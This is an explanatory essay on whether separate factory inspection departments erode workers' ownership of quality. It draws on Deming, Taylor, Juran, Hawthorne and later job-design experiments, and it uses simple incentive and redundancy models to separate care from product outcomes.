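# Separate Inspection Departments and the Loss of Producer Ownership of Quality

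## The claim that inspection weakens the maker's care

In manufacturing, inspection means examining finished or part-finished work to separate the good from the bad. Early in the twentieth century, many American factories gave that job to a separate department, whose inspectors reported to their own chief instead of to the production supervisors. Critics later argued that workers in these factories learned to leave quality to the inspectors and took less care over their own work.

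The best known of these critics is W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who taught quality control in Japan after the Second World War. In his 1982 book *Out of the Crisis*, he told managers to "cease dependence on inspection to achieve quality", as quoted in Curious Cat's *Cease Dependence on Inspection*. A 1987 article in the business magazine *Inc.*, quoted at length in Lean Blog's *Throwback Thursday* (2015), attributes two complaints to him. The first is that if the production process is good enough, checking every item is as wasteful as a shopper opening every package in the supermarket. The second is that a company that relies on a quality-control department is indirectly telling its workers "that high quality isn't their job".

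The complaint that inspection is wasteful could be right even if no worker ever noticed the inspectors. The complaint that it makes workers less careful is about behaviour, and it applies to any work that somebody else checks later. Software companies argued over this second complaint when they had separate testing teams. It has come up again with AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps using tools, such as writing and running code, and whose work people or other programs then review.

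### Two versions of the claim

The maker (or producer) is the person, team or agent that does the work. A maker has ownership of quality if they treat the correctness of the work as their own job, check it, and answer for defects. A self-check is the maker's own test before handing the work on. Later review is any check after hand-over by someone other than the maker, human or machine, and factory inspection is the oldest kind. The first-pass defect rate is the share of work that is defective at hand-over. The catch rate is the share of those defects that later review finds. An escaped defect is one that passes every check and reaches the user.

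The weaker version, the care claim, is that adding a later review raises the first-pass defect rate. The stronger version, the product claim, is that it raises the number of escaped defects, so that users get worse goods than they would with no inspection. The product claim needs its own argument because the review also removes defects, though people easily move to it from the care claim without one.

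The claim that inspection weakens the maker's care is hard to test, because somebody has to count the defects at hand-over, and that count is itself an inspection. Makers who know about the count may change how they work. A clean test would compare the same makers doing the same work with and without a later inspection, and would count the defects without the makers' knowledge.

Four explanations are often given for why later inspection might make the maker less careful. Other people may bear the consequences of the defects that inspection catches, which gives the maker less reason to avoid them. Each person may do less because others share the duty. The maker may stop hearing how the work turned out, and so stop learning from it. Or managers may blame the inspector for any defects that get through and press the maker only for output. In *A History of Managing for Quality in the United States*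 (1995), the quality-management writer Joseph Juran uses this last explanation to account for the belief that quality belonged to the inspection department. The four can operate together, but they call for different remedies.

### Who pays for a caught defect

Who pays for repairs can change a maker's behaviour without changing the maker's character or attitude. In an invented example, a maker produces parts in batches of 1,000. Taking care costs the maker $1,000 a batch in time and cuts defects from 50 to 20. Each defect that escapes costs the maker $100, for example in a warranty claim.

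With no inspection, every defect reaches users. Taking care costs the maker $1,000 and prevents 30 defects, which saves $3,000. The maker therefore takes care, and the remaining 20 defects reach users.

Now the factory adds inspectors who catch 80 percent of defects, and a repair crew fixes what they catch at no charge to the maker. Only one defect in five costs the maker $100, so the expected cost of a defect falls to $20. Care now saves the maker 30 × $20 = $600, which is less than it costs, so the maker stops taking it. First-pass defects rise to 50, of which the inspectors catch 40 and miss 10.

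If the inspectors instead send each caught defect back and the maker pays $20 to repair it, a defect costs the maker 0.2 × $100 + 0.8 × $20 = $36 on average. Care then saves the maker $1,080, just enough to be worth it.

| Arrangement | Expected cost of a defect to the maker | What care saves the maker | Defects at hand-over | Escaped defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inspection | $100 | $3,000 | 20 | 20 |
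| Inspectors catch 80%, others repair | $20 | $600 | 50 | 10 |
| Inspectors catch 80%, maker repairs at $20 | $36 | $1,080 | 20 | 4 |

In the middle row, the maker produces two and a half times as many defects as before, but users receive half as many as they did, so the claim about care is true even though the claim about the product is false.

The standard accounting of quality costs helps explain the middle row. The Project Management Institute's *Some Independent Views* divides these costs into prevention, appraisal, internal failure (defects found before the product leaves) and external failure (defects found after). The maker's care counts as prevention, and when a separate crew repairs defects for free, the maker still bears the full cost of prevention but no longer bears the cost of internal failure.

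Ye (2026), in *Washed Out by the Crowd?*, derives the same effect in general form. An analyst files a report, later reviewers revise it, and the organisation can base the analyst's pay only on the record that remains. Let Δ be the amount by which effort raises the chance that the first report is right, *S* the chance that a correct first report is still correct after review, and *R* the chance that review repairs a mistaken one. Effort then raises the chance of a correct final result by Δ(*S* − *R*). With *S* = 1 and *R* = 0.8, review removes four-fifths of the effect of effort on the outcome, which is the fall from $3,000 to $600. Ye proposes rewarding the analyst when the first and final reports agree. Effort raises the chance of agreement by Δ(*S* + *R* − 1), or 0.8Δ here, so this reward gives a stronger incentive than paying on the final outcome whenever *R* exceeds one half. The factory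 equivalent would be to pay makers for parts that pass inspection the first time. The reward is useless if reviewers accept every report unchanged, because bad reports then earn it as often as good ones. Ye's paper is a preliminary draft and wholly theoretical, so it shows that the incentive shrinks but not how much real makers respond.

Charging the maker for rejects also assumes that inspectors reject the right parts. In See's *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*, a study at Sandia National Laboratories, which works on American nuclear weapons, 82 inspectors examined 140 parts for eight kinds of defect. They correctly rejected 85 percent of the defective items, against an industry average of 80 percent, but they also rejected 35 percent of the good ones. At that false rejection rate, inspectors in the example would send back 10 or 11 of the 30 parts that care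 turns from bad to good. At $20 each, this would reduce the maker's gain from $1,080 to $870, less than the $1,000 cost of care, so the maker would give it up again. The break-even point is a false rejection rate of about 13 percent. The 35 percent rate is a bad case, since See describes the scrap rate in the experiment as higher than visual inspection usually produces.

The same issue arises in contracts between firms. *The Delivery and Control of Quality in Supplier-Producer Contracts* models how price rebates and warranty costs affect a supplier's quality and the buyer's decision to inspect. In the model in *Vendor Certification and Appraisal*, a buyer inspects deliveries and charges the supplier a penalty for each defect found. When the inspection is very effective, the supplier is tempted to check too much before shipping, which causes delay, and the buyer has to pay extra to prevent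 this. Good inspection therefore need not make a producer careless, and much depends on what the producer is charged for defects.

A factory could test whether shifted costs are at work by keeping its inspectors and charging makers for the defects they catch. A fall in first-pass defects would be good evidence. Another sign would be care that weakens as inspectors improve. In the example with free repairs, the maker stops taking care once the catch rate passes two-thirds. Raising the rate from 60 to 80 percent therefore increases escaped defects from 8 to 10, which is still fewer than with no inspection.

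In this example, the careless maker costs the firm only slightly more than the careful one. If a repair costs $20 whoever does it, the careless maker's batch costs $1,800 in repairs and escaped defects, and the careful maker's batch costs $1,720, including the cost of the care. The inspectors' wages are the same in both cases. The $80 difference assumes that $100 covers the harm from an escaped defect, which may not be true for a brake or a drug.

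### When the finished product gets worse

The product claim has an exact condition. Call the first-pass defect rate without inspection *d*₀, the rate with inspection *d*₁, and the catch rate *r*. Without inspection every defect escapes, so the escape rate is *d*₀. With inspection it is *d*₁(1 − *r*). Inspection makes the finished product worse only if *d*₁(1 − *r*) > *d*₀, that is, if

*d*₁ / *d*₀ > 1 / (1 − *r*).

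At a catch rate of 80 percent, the right-hand side is 5, so users are worse off only if the maker's defect rate rises to more than five times its old level. In the example, it rose to 2.5 times its old level.

The result reverses if care cuts defects from 50 to 5 instead of 20. Without inspection, care saves the maker $4,500, so the maker takes care and 5 defects escape. With inspectors and free repairs, care saves only $900, so the maker stops taking care. First-pass defects rise from 5 to 50, and 10 reach users, twice as many as without inspection. Because the condition depends on a ratio, inspection can most easily increase escaped defects among the most careful makers. A shop with 50 defects per 1,000 would have to reach 250 to meet the condition, which is hard to imagine, while a shop with 1 would only have to reach 6.

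*The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, by See, Drury and colleagues, puts the error rate in most inspection tasks at 20 to 30 percent, based on work from 1975, and adds that missed defects are much more common than false alarms. If the errors are mostly misses, inspectors catch 70 to 80 percent of defects, and the maker's defects would have to rise to between about 3.3 and 5 times their original level to cancel the benefit of inspection. For liquid penetrant testing, which uses a dye to reveal surface cracks, the paper reports that some studies found detection rates of only around 50 percent. At that rate, a doubling of the maker's defects would cancel the benefit.

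See and colleagues list the defect rate among the factors that affect how well inspectors perform, so a change in the maker's work can also change the catch rate. Because the condition treats the catch rate as fixed, anyone applying the formula should measure *r* with the inspectors in place and the makers already used to them.

### Shared duty, lost feedback and pressure for output

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan warns that adding security forces at nuclear sites may reduce security, partly because of what he calls social shirking. Cheng's short model of this idea in *Redundancy and Reliability* (2005) separates the claim about the maker's care from the claim about the product.

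In Cheng's model *n* people look independently for the same error. If all of them miss it, the system fails and each one suffers a punishment *B*. Each chooses a miss rate π, and a lower miss rate takes more effort, at a cost *c*(π). With π₀ as the chance that there is an error at all, each person settles where the cost of a little more effort equals its benefit:

−*c*′(π) = π₀πⁿ⁻¹*B*.

Adding a person shrinks the right-hand side, because a colleague will probably find what this person misses. Everyone's miss rate therefore goes up, whatever the shape of the cost. The system as a whole may still fail less often. Multiplying both sides by π shows that its chance of failure, π₀πⁿ, equals −π*c*′(π)/*B*. Extra people reduce this chance only if −π*c*′(π) falls as π rises, which means that a 1 percent rise in the miss rate must lower the marginal cost of effort by more than 1 percent.

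For the borderline case, let *c*(π) = −ln π and *B* = 100 in the same units, and suppose the error is certainly present. One checker misses it 1 percent of the time, two checkers each miss it 10 percent of the time, and three each miss it about 22 percent of the time. The system fails 1 percent of the time in every case, because the drop in each checker's care exactly offsets the benefit of adding checkers.

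In a factory, the maker's self-check is one of the *n* checks and the inspector's is another. Cheng's free-riding closely resembles the shifted cost in the parts example, because the person who misses an error loses nothing if a colleague finds it. Under diffusion of responsibility, as psychologists use the term, people would ease off even if their own stake had not changed. To detect this, an experimenter would hold the maker's loss from each defect fixed and vary only whether the maker believes someone else will also check. Some later experiments on second checks have roughly this design.

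Losing feedback raises a maker's first-pass defect rate even if the maker tries as hard as ever. *Self-Control For Individuals and Teams (2016)* lists three things that Juran, in 1968, said workers need to control their own quality. They must be able to know what they are supposed to do, know whether they are doing it, and change if they are not. An inspection department that sorts the parts and sends the rejects to a repair crew can keep workers from learning their results, even though their instructions and tools stay the same. The damage is likely to build up slowly and to be worst among new workers, who have the most to learn. By contrast, a change in who pays for defects should affect quality as soon as makers notice it.

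Returning bad parts to the workers who made them is a remedy for shifted costs, but it also shows the workers what went wrong, so an improvement could come from either the cost or the information. A monthly bill for rejects would impose the cost with very little of the information. Reporting every defect to the worker responsible, without charge, would provide only the information. If that lowers the first-pass defect rate, lost feedback was part of the trouble.

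Deming's 14 points for management address pressure from managers, demanding that supervisors' responsibility "must be changed from sheer numbers to quality" (Institute for Manufacturing, *Deming's 14 points*). *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) provides good experimental evidence of what happens when a firm rewards numbers alone. The study covered 126 workers who made GPS devices, alarms and clocks at five firms in Fujian, China. The firms inspected quality only lightly and did not trace bad units to the workers who had made them. The researchers offered some workers a bonus for quantity, worth about 40 percent of base pay. They also hired inspectors to check every unit and record its maker, in secret because counting defects openly might change how people worked. Output rose by 16.2 percent and the defect rate by 72.4 percent.

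The defect rate rose by 97 percent among workers on a flat hourly wage, but the rise was not statistically significant among those already on piece rates, whose pay had always depended on quantity. *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2018), the journal version, confirms that pattern. The 2015 paper also cites an earlier experiment in one of the same factories, in which a quantity bonus produced no detectable loss of quality on tasks where managers could see the quality of the work. That visibility seems to have been enough to keep workers careful, even though they weren't paid for quality.

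A 72.4 percent rise means 1.724 times the old defect rate, so by the condition above a later review would need to catch only about 42 percent of defects to leave users better off than before the bonus. For the flat-wage workers, it would need to catch 49 percent. Ordinary inspectors catch more than that. The experiment cannot show whether inspection departments cause such pressure, because the researchers introduced the bonus themselves and left the firms' inspection unchanged. Testing that link would take factories that added or removed an inspection department, with records of what managers asked of the makers before and after.

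## Inspection becomes a separate job, 1880s to 1945

Before factories, a master craftsman trained apprentices and inspected the goods before selling them. According to Juran, most craftsmen sold to people nearby, so they had a strong personal reason to get the work right.

Factories divided the old trades into narrow tasks, and many craftsmen became factory hands who did only one of them. The larger production departments hired full-time inspectors, who reported to their department's production supervisor. Many workers therefore had somebody checking their parts before any factory set up a separate inspection department. The supervisor was responsible for both output and quality and could overrule an inspector who held up too much work.

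Factories later moved these inspectors under a chief of their own. This probably changed little at the worker's bench, where an inspector still checked the parts. It changed the supervisor's job much more, because someone outside the department now decided whether its work was good enough. If separate inspection departments made workers less careful, much of the effect probably came through what supervisors asked of them.

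### Taylor's eight bosses

In an ordinary machine shop of the 1880s, each group of machinists had one gang boss, who planned the work, checked it, set piece rates, kept order and pushed the men to work faster. In *Shop Management*, the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor (1911) argued that hardly anyone could do all of this well. He thought that the honesty and cautious judgment needed to check quality were rarely found in the kind of "hustler" who could get men to work fast. He proposed splitting the job among eight bosses, each with authority over every worker on matters within his specialty, which he called functional foremanship.

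| Boss | Where he worked | What he did |
|---|---|---|
| Order of work and route clerk | Planning room | Set the path of each piece through the shop and the order of jobs |
| Instruction card clerk | Planning room | Wrote out how to do each job and how long it should take |
| Time and cost clerk | Planning room | Collected the records of time and cost |
| Shop disciplinarian | Planning room | Dealt with lateness, disobedience and repeated failure |
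| Gang boss | Shop floor | Kept work ready and showed men how to set it in the machine |
| Speed boss | Shop floor | Made sure that men used the right tools, cuts and speeds |
| Inspector | Shop floor | Answered for quality |
| Repair boss | Shop floor | Made sure that men cleaned and maintained their machines |

Taylor wrote that the inspector was "responsible for the quality of the work", and that workmen and speed bosses had to finish the work to suit him. Read alone, the quoted phrase assigns the inspector the responsibility that later critics said workers had lost.

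Taylor first tried the idea in 1882 and 1883, as foreman of a small machine shop at the Midvale Steel Company in Philadelphia. He introduced five of the eight roles, including the inspector, and acted as disciplinarian himself. The clerks dealt with the men mostly in writing, so he did not see the arrangement as a new principle until he told the inspector to go straight to the men instead of through the gang boss. Midvale's owners and managers firmly believed that a workman should have only one boss, so Taylor let the system run for years before he dared to recommend it to them.

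For large shops he wanted a chief inspector to train the inspectors and settle their disputes with the other bosses. If the chiefs could not agree, the assistant superintendent would decide. The inspectors would have their own chief and would not answer to the bosses who drove production, so they would be very nearly a separate inspection department.

### Why the inspector came first

Taylor wanted the inspector to be the first of the new bosses the men met. He wanted inspection working smoothly before anyone tried to raise output, because otherwise quality would probably fall.

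The pay system Taylor used at Midvale shows why. For several years, machinists there had earned 50 cents for each standard steel forging they turned, and had finished four or five a day. In 1884 he offered them 35 cents each if they finished ten in a day, and only 25 cents each if they finished fewer. Ten forgings earned $3.50 and nine earned $2.25, so finishing the tenth added $1.25 to a machinist's pay, more than a third of the day's total.

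Suppose a machinist can finish ten forgings only by botching one. If nobody inspects them, he gains $1.25 by handing in the bad one. If an inspector rejects it and the shop does not count it, he gains nothing. Under this kind of pay, inspection gives the worker a reason to be careful. Inspection had the opposite effect in the earlier example of the repair crew, because the crew fixed rejected parts at no charge to the maker.

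Taylor wanted workers to face consequences for defective work. He wanted the employment office to record each man's spoiled work, and he described fines for it. The fines would go into an accident insurance fund for the workers, so the company would not profit from them.

Taylor also expected the inspector to teach. In his later *The Principles of Scientific Management*, the inspector makes sure that the worker understands the drawings, then shows him where the work must be exact and where it can be rough and quick. In Lillian Gilbreth's account in *The Psychology of Management*, the inspector examined the first piece of a job while the worker was making it and again when it was finished, and reported on it before the worker went on to the rest. The worker learned at once whether he had understood the instructions, and a mistake spoiled one piece instead of a whole batch. Gilbreth also wanted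 inspectors to give constructive criticism and help the worker and foreman rescue condemned material.

### Whether Taylor took quality from the worker

Later writers usually judge Taylor harshly. In *The History of Quality in Industry*, a Sandia National Laboratories report, Kolb and Hoover (2012) write that his system stripped factory workers of power and had a largely negative effect on quality. They give no defect rates to support the claim about quality.

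Taylor wanted to move "all possible brain work" out of the shop and into the planning department. Workers had to get used to obeying directions on details they had previously settled themselves. He admitted that men new to the system often complained that they were "not allowed to think or move" without interference. He replied that surgeons also learn under close supervision, with standard instruments and methods, and become more capable. The comparison is weak, because a trained surgeon eventually decides how to operate, while Taylor's machinist went on working from instruction cards. Taylor did say that a workman who proposed a better method should have it tested and receive a cash premium if it proved better.

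Taylor also denied that workers had much responsibility to lose. Some managers defended the old arrangement, in which each man chose his own methods and answered for the results. Taylor thought this defence reasonable in principle, but claimed that in 99 cases out of 100 the man chose his methods and nobody held him to account unless his work was almost scandalously bad or slow. The figure is rhetorical, and Taylor made his living by selling the alternative. Still, the craftsman who answered to his own customers had left most large factories before Taylor arrived, and it is not obvious that the machinist who replaced him owned quality in the same sense.

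A worker in a shop designed by Taylor would hear about his defects promptly and pay for at least some of them, but he could not decide how to do the job or how good was good enough. A man who only has to satisfy an inspector may stop asking whether a part is right once he knows it will pass. If Taylor's system made workers less careful, this loss of judgment seems a more likely cause than shifted costs or missing feedback, though Taylor's books contain no measurements that would settle the question.

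### The bicycle-ball inspectors

Taylor's fullest account of quality control concerns workers who were inspectors. The Symonds Rolling Machine Company in Fitchburg, Massachusetts, made steel balls for bicycle bearings, and about 120 young women inspected many millions of them a year. Each woman rolled a row of balls in the crease between two fingers of her left hand, under a strong light, and used a magnet to pick out any that were dented, soft, scratched or cracked. The women had done this for years, ten and a half hours a day, for a fixed daily wage.

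Before trying to speed up the inspectors, Taylor's team set up what he called over-inspection. Each day four especially trusted women re-examined lots that the regular inspectors had passed the day before. The foreman changed the lot numbers so that the four could not tell whose work they were checking. The chief inspector then re-examined one of these lots.

Every two or three days the foreman also prepared a test lot with a counted number of perfect balls and a recorded number of each kind of defect. Neither the regular inspectors nor the over-inspectors could tell it from ordinary work. Because the foreman knew what was in the test lot, which nobody knew for an ordinary lot, he could calculate what share of each kind of defect an inspector had caught and how many good balls she had thrown out.

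The team then introduced piece work. According to *Shop Management*, the higher rate rewarded accuracy instead of output, and the over-inspected lots determined who earned it. The team also measured each woman's work hourly, sent help to anyone who was falling behind, cut the working day to eight and a half hours, added rest breaks and seated the women too far apart to talk.

Thirty-five women ended up doing the work of 120, and weekly pay rose from $3.50–$4.50 to $6.50–$9.00. Taylor reports that the old system had left 58 percent more defective balls in the finished product than the new one, so the new system let through about 37 percent fewer. *Shop Management* describes this as accuracy "one-third greater", but *The Principles of Scientific Management* gives the gain as two-thirds. Both may come from the same count, with 37 percent rounded to one-third and 58 percent to two-thirds. Neither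 figure shows what share of the defective balls the inspectors caught.

The women's product was sorted balls, so in this factory they were the makers and over-inspection was the later review. The work they handed over improved when the later review was added, which is the opposite of what the care claim predicts. But this is far from a clean test, because the team changed pay, hours, breaks, seating and supervision at the same time and dismissed many of the women. Taylor gave most of the credit to choosing women with quick perception. He also followed ten experienced inspectors throughout, and by September they were handling 2.42 times as many balls a day as in March. Better selection cannot explain their gain, but it is a gain in speed, and Taylor does not make clear whether the accuracy figure applies to these ten separately.

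Unlike ordinary factory inspection, over-inspection could cover only a small part of the factory's output, because the four women each re-examined one lot a day. Most of the defects that a regular inspector missed would still reach customers, so she could not rely on anyone downstream to catch them. The lots that the four did check affected her pay. Over-inspection was therefore closer to an audit, which samples the work to judge the worker, than to a check on every ball. An audit leaves nearly all the responsibility with the original worker and makes neglect more likely to be noticed.

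### Juran's account of the central departments

Juran instead traces central inspection departments to the Taylor system, which he credits with helping to make the United States the world leader in productivity. In his account, the emphasis on productivity hurt quality. To restore the balance, factory managers moved the existing inspectors out of the production departments and into central inspection departments, each under a chief inspector. Production supervisors bitterly opposed the change.

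The supervisors opposed losing the inspectors, perhaps because they wanted to remain responsible for the quality of their own work, or perhaps because they wanted to keep passing doubtful parts when a schedule was tight. In the second case, managers had good reason to take the inspectors away from them. Juran does not say which motive they had, although the second fits better with his view that output had been crowding out quality.

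The new departments existed to keep defective goods from customers. Their inspectors commonly sampled raw materials and half-finished goods to accept or reject whole lots, and usually checked finished goods in detail. When a bad product reached a customer, senior managers were more likely to ask the chief inspector why he had let it out than to ask the production manager why his department had made it that way.

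The worker at the bench could feel the effect of these conversations without knowing about them. His supervisor, who assigned his work, had more to fear from a missed schedule than from a defect.

### One employee in eight at Hawthorne

Juran's main example is the Hawthorne Works near Chicago, which belonged to Western Electric, the manufacturing arm of the Bell telephone system. At its peak, around 1928, Hawthorne employed more than 40,000 people. About one in eight of them, 5,200 people, worked in the quality department, though they may not all have been inspectors. The production departments had orders to meet schedules, achieve high productivity and maintain piecework earnings, and they left quality to the inspection department.

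Mike Richman, publisher of *Quality Digest*, writes in an obituary that Juran joined Hawthorne's inspection division after leaving university in 1924. Juran traced the causes of defects and worked out remedies, but nobody applied them. His boss explained that production was not the inspection department's concern. Richman also puts Hawthorne's workforce at more than 40,000, but he gives no number for inspection, so the 5,200 figure depends on Juran's account.

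The unused remedies suggest that part of Hawthorne's trouble had little to do with how much workers cared. Juran lists other reasons for defects and delay. Manufacturing planners did not know how to measure a machine's natural variation. The plant grouped its machines by type, so parts travelled long distances and piled up between operations.

An invented example shows how much the planners' gap could matter. Suppose a lathe cuts shafts whose diameters follow a bell curve around the correct size, with a standard deviation of one thousandth of an inch. If the drawing allows an error of two thousandths either way, about 46 shafts in 1,000 will fall outside the limits, however carefully the operator works. If it allows three thousandths, about 3 will. A manager who sees 46 rejects and doesn't know how much the machine varies may well conclude that the operator is careless.

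Most of the measuring instruments at Hawthorne were go/no-go gauges, which show only whether a part is inside the limits. They are convenient for sorting but much less useful to an operator who wants to know whether his parts are drifting towards a limit, because every acceptable part gives the same reading. In the mid-1920s the physicist Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories developed the control chart, which plots measurements over time so that drift becomes visible early. According to Juran, the chart aroused little interest at Hawthorne, while sampling methods for inspectors spread through the Bell companies. Hawthorne's tools therefore suited inspectors better than operators, which would weaken an operator's control over quality even if his attitude stayed the same.

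### Inspection in the Second World War

American military buyers usually gave contracts to the lowest bidder and inspected the goods on delivery, often unit by unit. They kept this system when war production began, and the volume of goods forced a huge expansion of the inspection forces. Juran describes serious problems with recruiting, training and keeping inspectors, but he gives no figures for the expansion.

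To ease the load on inspectors, the armed forces made more use of sampling, which reduced the number of units an inspector had to handle in each lot. With help from Bell specialists, they adapted the Bell sampling tables and wrote them into military contracts. Many contractors put the same tables into their contracts with suppliers, which spread a standard form of inspection at hand-over to firms further down the supply chain.

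The government still gave priority to delivery. By Juran's account, contractors won the prized Army-Navy "E" award for meeting schedules. Factories thus ended the war with far more inspection than before and an even stronger habit of putting volume first.

### Whether inspection caused carelessness or answered it

In every account of the period described here, pressure for output came before the separate inspector. Midvale was already paying by the piece when Taylor introduced his inspector. Gilbreth quotes a writer named Schloss, who warned that a foreman with a bonus for quantity might sacrifice quality to speed and recommended "a distinct staff of inspectors" as the best safeguard. Juran, a critic of the departments, also says that managers created them because quality had already suffered. The departments were at least partly a response to a decline in care, so finding careless workers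 in a factory with many inspectors does not show that the inspectors made them careless.

Kolb and Hoover write that products were becoming more complicated and jobs more specialised, which created a need for inspection even apart from Taylor. The University of Alberta's course notes *Frederick Winslow Taylor* attribute the drive to reduce workers' skills to larger factories and more specialised machines rather than to Taylor. If so, narrow jobs could have both weakened workers' control over quality and made inspectors necessary, without either effect causing the other.

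Taylor and Juran disagree about the order of events. Taylor told managers to set up inspection before raising output, while Juran says inspection departments came after quality had suffered. Both could be right if many factories pushed for more output without adopting Taylor's safeguards, and Taylor complained that companies did this. In one establishment of 3,000 to 4,000 workers, managers ignored his advice to go slowly and did not train the new foremen. They gave the time-study results to old-style foremen, who used them to drive the men harder, and a series of strikes followed. Taylor does not mention quality in this case, but a factory run that way would have had good reason to want more inspectors soon afterwards.

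Juran's version has become the standard one, but its repetition adds less support than it seems to. Kolb and Hoover tell nearly the same story, with Taylorism hurting quality and inspection departments following, but they cite Juran's own books. Juran published his history in 1995, almost seventy years after the period at Hawthorne he describes. The inspection division already existed when he arrived there in 1924, so he saw how it worked but not why managers had set it up. He had also spent decades advising companies to rely less on inspection. None of this makes him wrong, but his description of the late 1920s deserves more weight than his account of the origins.

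If separate inspection was a response to workers taking less care and also made them less careful, defects in the work they handed over should have risen twice. The first rise would have come when managers pushed for output, and the second after the inspection department opened, even with piece rates and schedules unchanged. Neither Taylor nor Juran gives figures that would show this.

Managers at the time could easily have missed the second rise. Suppose a factory makes 20 defects per 1,000 parts, and a push for output raises this to 35. The managers set up an inspection department that catches 80 percent of defects, so only 7 reach customers. The supervisors, no longer blamed for defects, push harder, and defects at hand-over rise to 60. Now 12 reach customers, still far fewer than the 35 before the department opened. Managers who judged by customer complaints would think inspection had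 succeeded, and customers would indeed be better off than before it began. Only a count of defects at hand-over would show that the makers were producing three times as many as at the start.

Events just after the war are some evidence that output pressure can lower quality without any change in inspection. Consumer goods were scarce, experienced manufacturers put volume first to win market share, and Juran says quality fell severely during the rest of the 1940s. Those manufacturers' inspection departments were not new. However, new and inexperienced competitors also contributed to the decline, and Juran gives no measurements.

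His history gives little support to the claim that inspection made the finished product worse. He thought the system was wasteful and blamed it for leaving production departments indifferent to quality, but he also writes that many American goods earned a good reputation under it and that American companies led the world in quality in some product lines. Relying on inspectors did not put a company at a disadvantage as long as its competitors did the same.

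## Studies of workers under inspection, 1950s to 1970s

Taylor reported on factories that he had reorganised himself, and Juran wrote about Hawthorne long after he had left it. In the 1950s researchers began to change factory jobs deliberately and record what happened. They mostly wanted to know whether managers had divided factory work too finely. Few set out to study inspection, but it was one of the tasks they could hand back to the worker.

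According to the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, these researchers were trying to reverse the Taylorist pattern of narrow jobs and separate quality control. Clowe (1969), in *Job Content and Worker Responses*, lists the arguments for this pattern, including the claims that specialised jobs improve quality and reduce the need for inspectors. One critic he cites, Georges Friedmann, wanted workers to take on more steps of the assembly, set up and maintain their own equipment, and inspect their own work.

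### Whole jobs at a hospital-appliance factory

A. R. N. Marks tested the critics' view in his 1954 doctoral thesis at the University of California, Berkeley. He expected workers to produce more and better goods if their jobs combined related tasks, included the last steps of the process and gave them more decisions to make. Job design researcher Louis Davis published accounts of the experiment in 1956 and 1957.

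He worked in one department of a unionised company that made hospital appliances. Its 29 workers assembled the product on a line that moved at a mechanically set pace. The line had run for four years, and Marks used its average daily output as the standard. According to Clowe, he then tried three other arrangements in this order:

| Arrangement | Time observed | The worker's job | Daily output |
|---|---|---|---|
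| Original line | In use for four years | Part of the assembly, at the line's pace | The standard |
| Line without mechanical pacing | 2 days | Part of the assembly, at the workers' own pace | Below standard |
| Individual stations in one room | 2 days | The whole assembly, own inspection and fetching supplies | Below standard |
| Individual stations in the main assembly area | 6 days | The whole assembly at an individual station | Below standard on average, above it on the sixth day |

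Over the last six days, defective assemblies fell to a quarter of their average on the original line.

The workers had only eight days at individual stations, compared with four years on the line, so they could probably have produced more with practice than their low average output. Their output was also rising over the six days, but one day above the standard is weak evidence that they would have stayed above it.

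Output per assembler also leaves out part of the saving. Marks reported that the new arrangement needed less inspection and less delivery of materials by other staff. Suppose three people had done that work for the 29 assemblers, and the line made 100 units a day, or 3.1 units for each of the 32 people. If the assemblers took over all of that work and made only 95 units, output would be 3.3 units per person, and the department would be more productive even though each assembler made less.

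### What the fall in defects could mean

The first-pass defect rate could have fallen to one quarter of its earlier level without the workers making fewer mistakes, if they found and corrected three-quarters of them at the bench. Ordinary factory inspectors catch about that share. Clowe does not say how many faults the workers corrected before handing a unit over, so the experiment does not show how much of the fall came from more careful assembly and how much from an added check. The difference matters to a manager because an added check takes working time on every unit.

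The total also doesn't show which faults workers tend to miss when they check their own work. They will probably notice a missing screw, but a worker who has misread the drawing will probably misread it again when checking the part. An inspector is more likely to find a fault caused by misreading.

Even a three-quarters fall in defects would not always justify removing the inspectors. Suppose the old line handed over 100 defective units and the new arrangement handed over 25 in the same period. If inspectors had been catching 80 percent of the old defects, 20 reached users, whereas all 25 would reach them with the inspectors gone. The change would leave users better off only if the inspectors had been catching fewer than 75 percent. If the inspectors stayed and still caught 80 percent, only 5 would reach users. Marks's result reflects well on the makers' work, but it does not show that self-inspection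 can replace later review.

The experiment also changed several things that could make a worker more careful. On the original line, 29 people shared responsibility for the product before any inspector saw it, whereas one person had all of it at an individual station, which greatly reduced diffusion of responsibility. That person also saw the finished unit and found out at once whether it was good, which restored the feedback that a narrow job removes. Marks noted that individual stations allowed managers to identify each worker's shortcomings in output and quality. The factories in the Fujian bonus experiment had no such check.

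The experiment bears on three of the four explanations for lost care (shifted costs, shared duty and missing feedback), but it cannot show how much each contributed. To separate them, Marks would have needed one stage in which workers stayed on the line but put their own mark on each part, which would have changed little besides traceability, and another in which they built the whole product while someone else inspected it. He came closer to isolating the fourth explanation, pressure for output, because he removed the mechanical pacing two days before he changed the jobs. But Clowe gives no defect figure for those two days, so we cannot tell whether workers took more care once the machine no longer set their pace.

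### Variety, novelty and attention

The whole job was also more interesting. In a 1952 survey that Clowe reproduces, Walker and Guest asked 180 assembly-line workers how interesting they found their work. Of those who performed a single operation, 33 percent called the job very or fairly interesting, compared with 69 percent of those who performed five or more. If interested workers make fewer mistakes, part of Marks's improvement came from variety, and a factory could have achieved that part without changing inspection.

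But variety alone may have less effect than these figures suggest. Kennedy and O'Neill compared assembly workers in a car plant with utility men, who did similar but more varied work, and found no difference in their attitudes to the work or their supervisors. Utility men in an upgraded job, who were responsible for work methods and training others, did have better attitudes. This suggests that responsibility, rather than variety, improves attitudes, although the plant may have upgraded men who were already more positive about it. Neither survey measured defects.

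Workers may also improve simply because something has changed or because researchers are paying attention to them. The idea that attention improves performance comes from experiments at the Hawthorne Works between 1924 and 1933. Marks's results suggest that attention alone did not raise output, since output fell when he stopped the mechanical pacing even though researchers were present. It is unclear whether attention reduced defects. He never returned to the original line to see if the defects came back, and six days is too short for novelty to wear off.

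In an experiment published in 1971, Bishop and Hill studied 48 clients of a sheltered workshop at Southern Illinois University that trained people with mental and physical disabilities. Some clients switched from sorting nuts to sorting bolts, or the reverse. Others got a larger job, assembling the nuts and bolts and packing them. The two changes had similar effects on output. The setting was far from an ordinary factory, and the researchers were not testing inspection, but the result is a reason for any trial that introduces self-inspection in a single step to include a group whose work changes in some irrelevant way.

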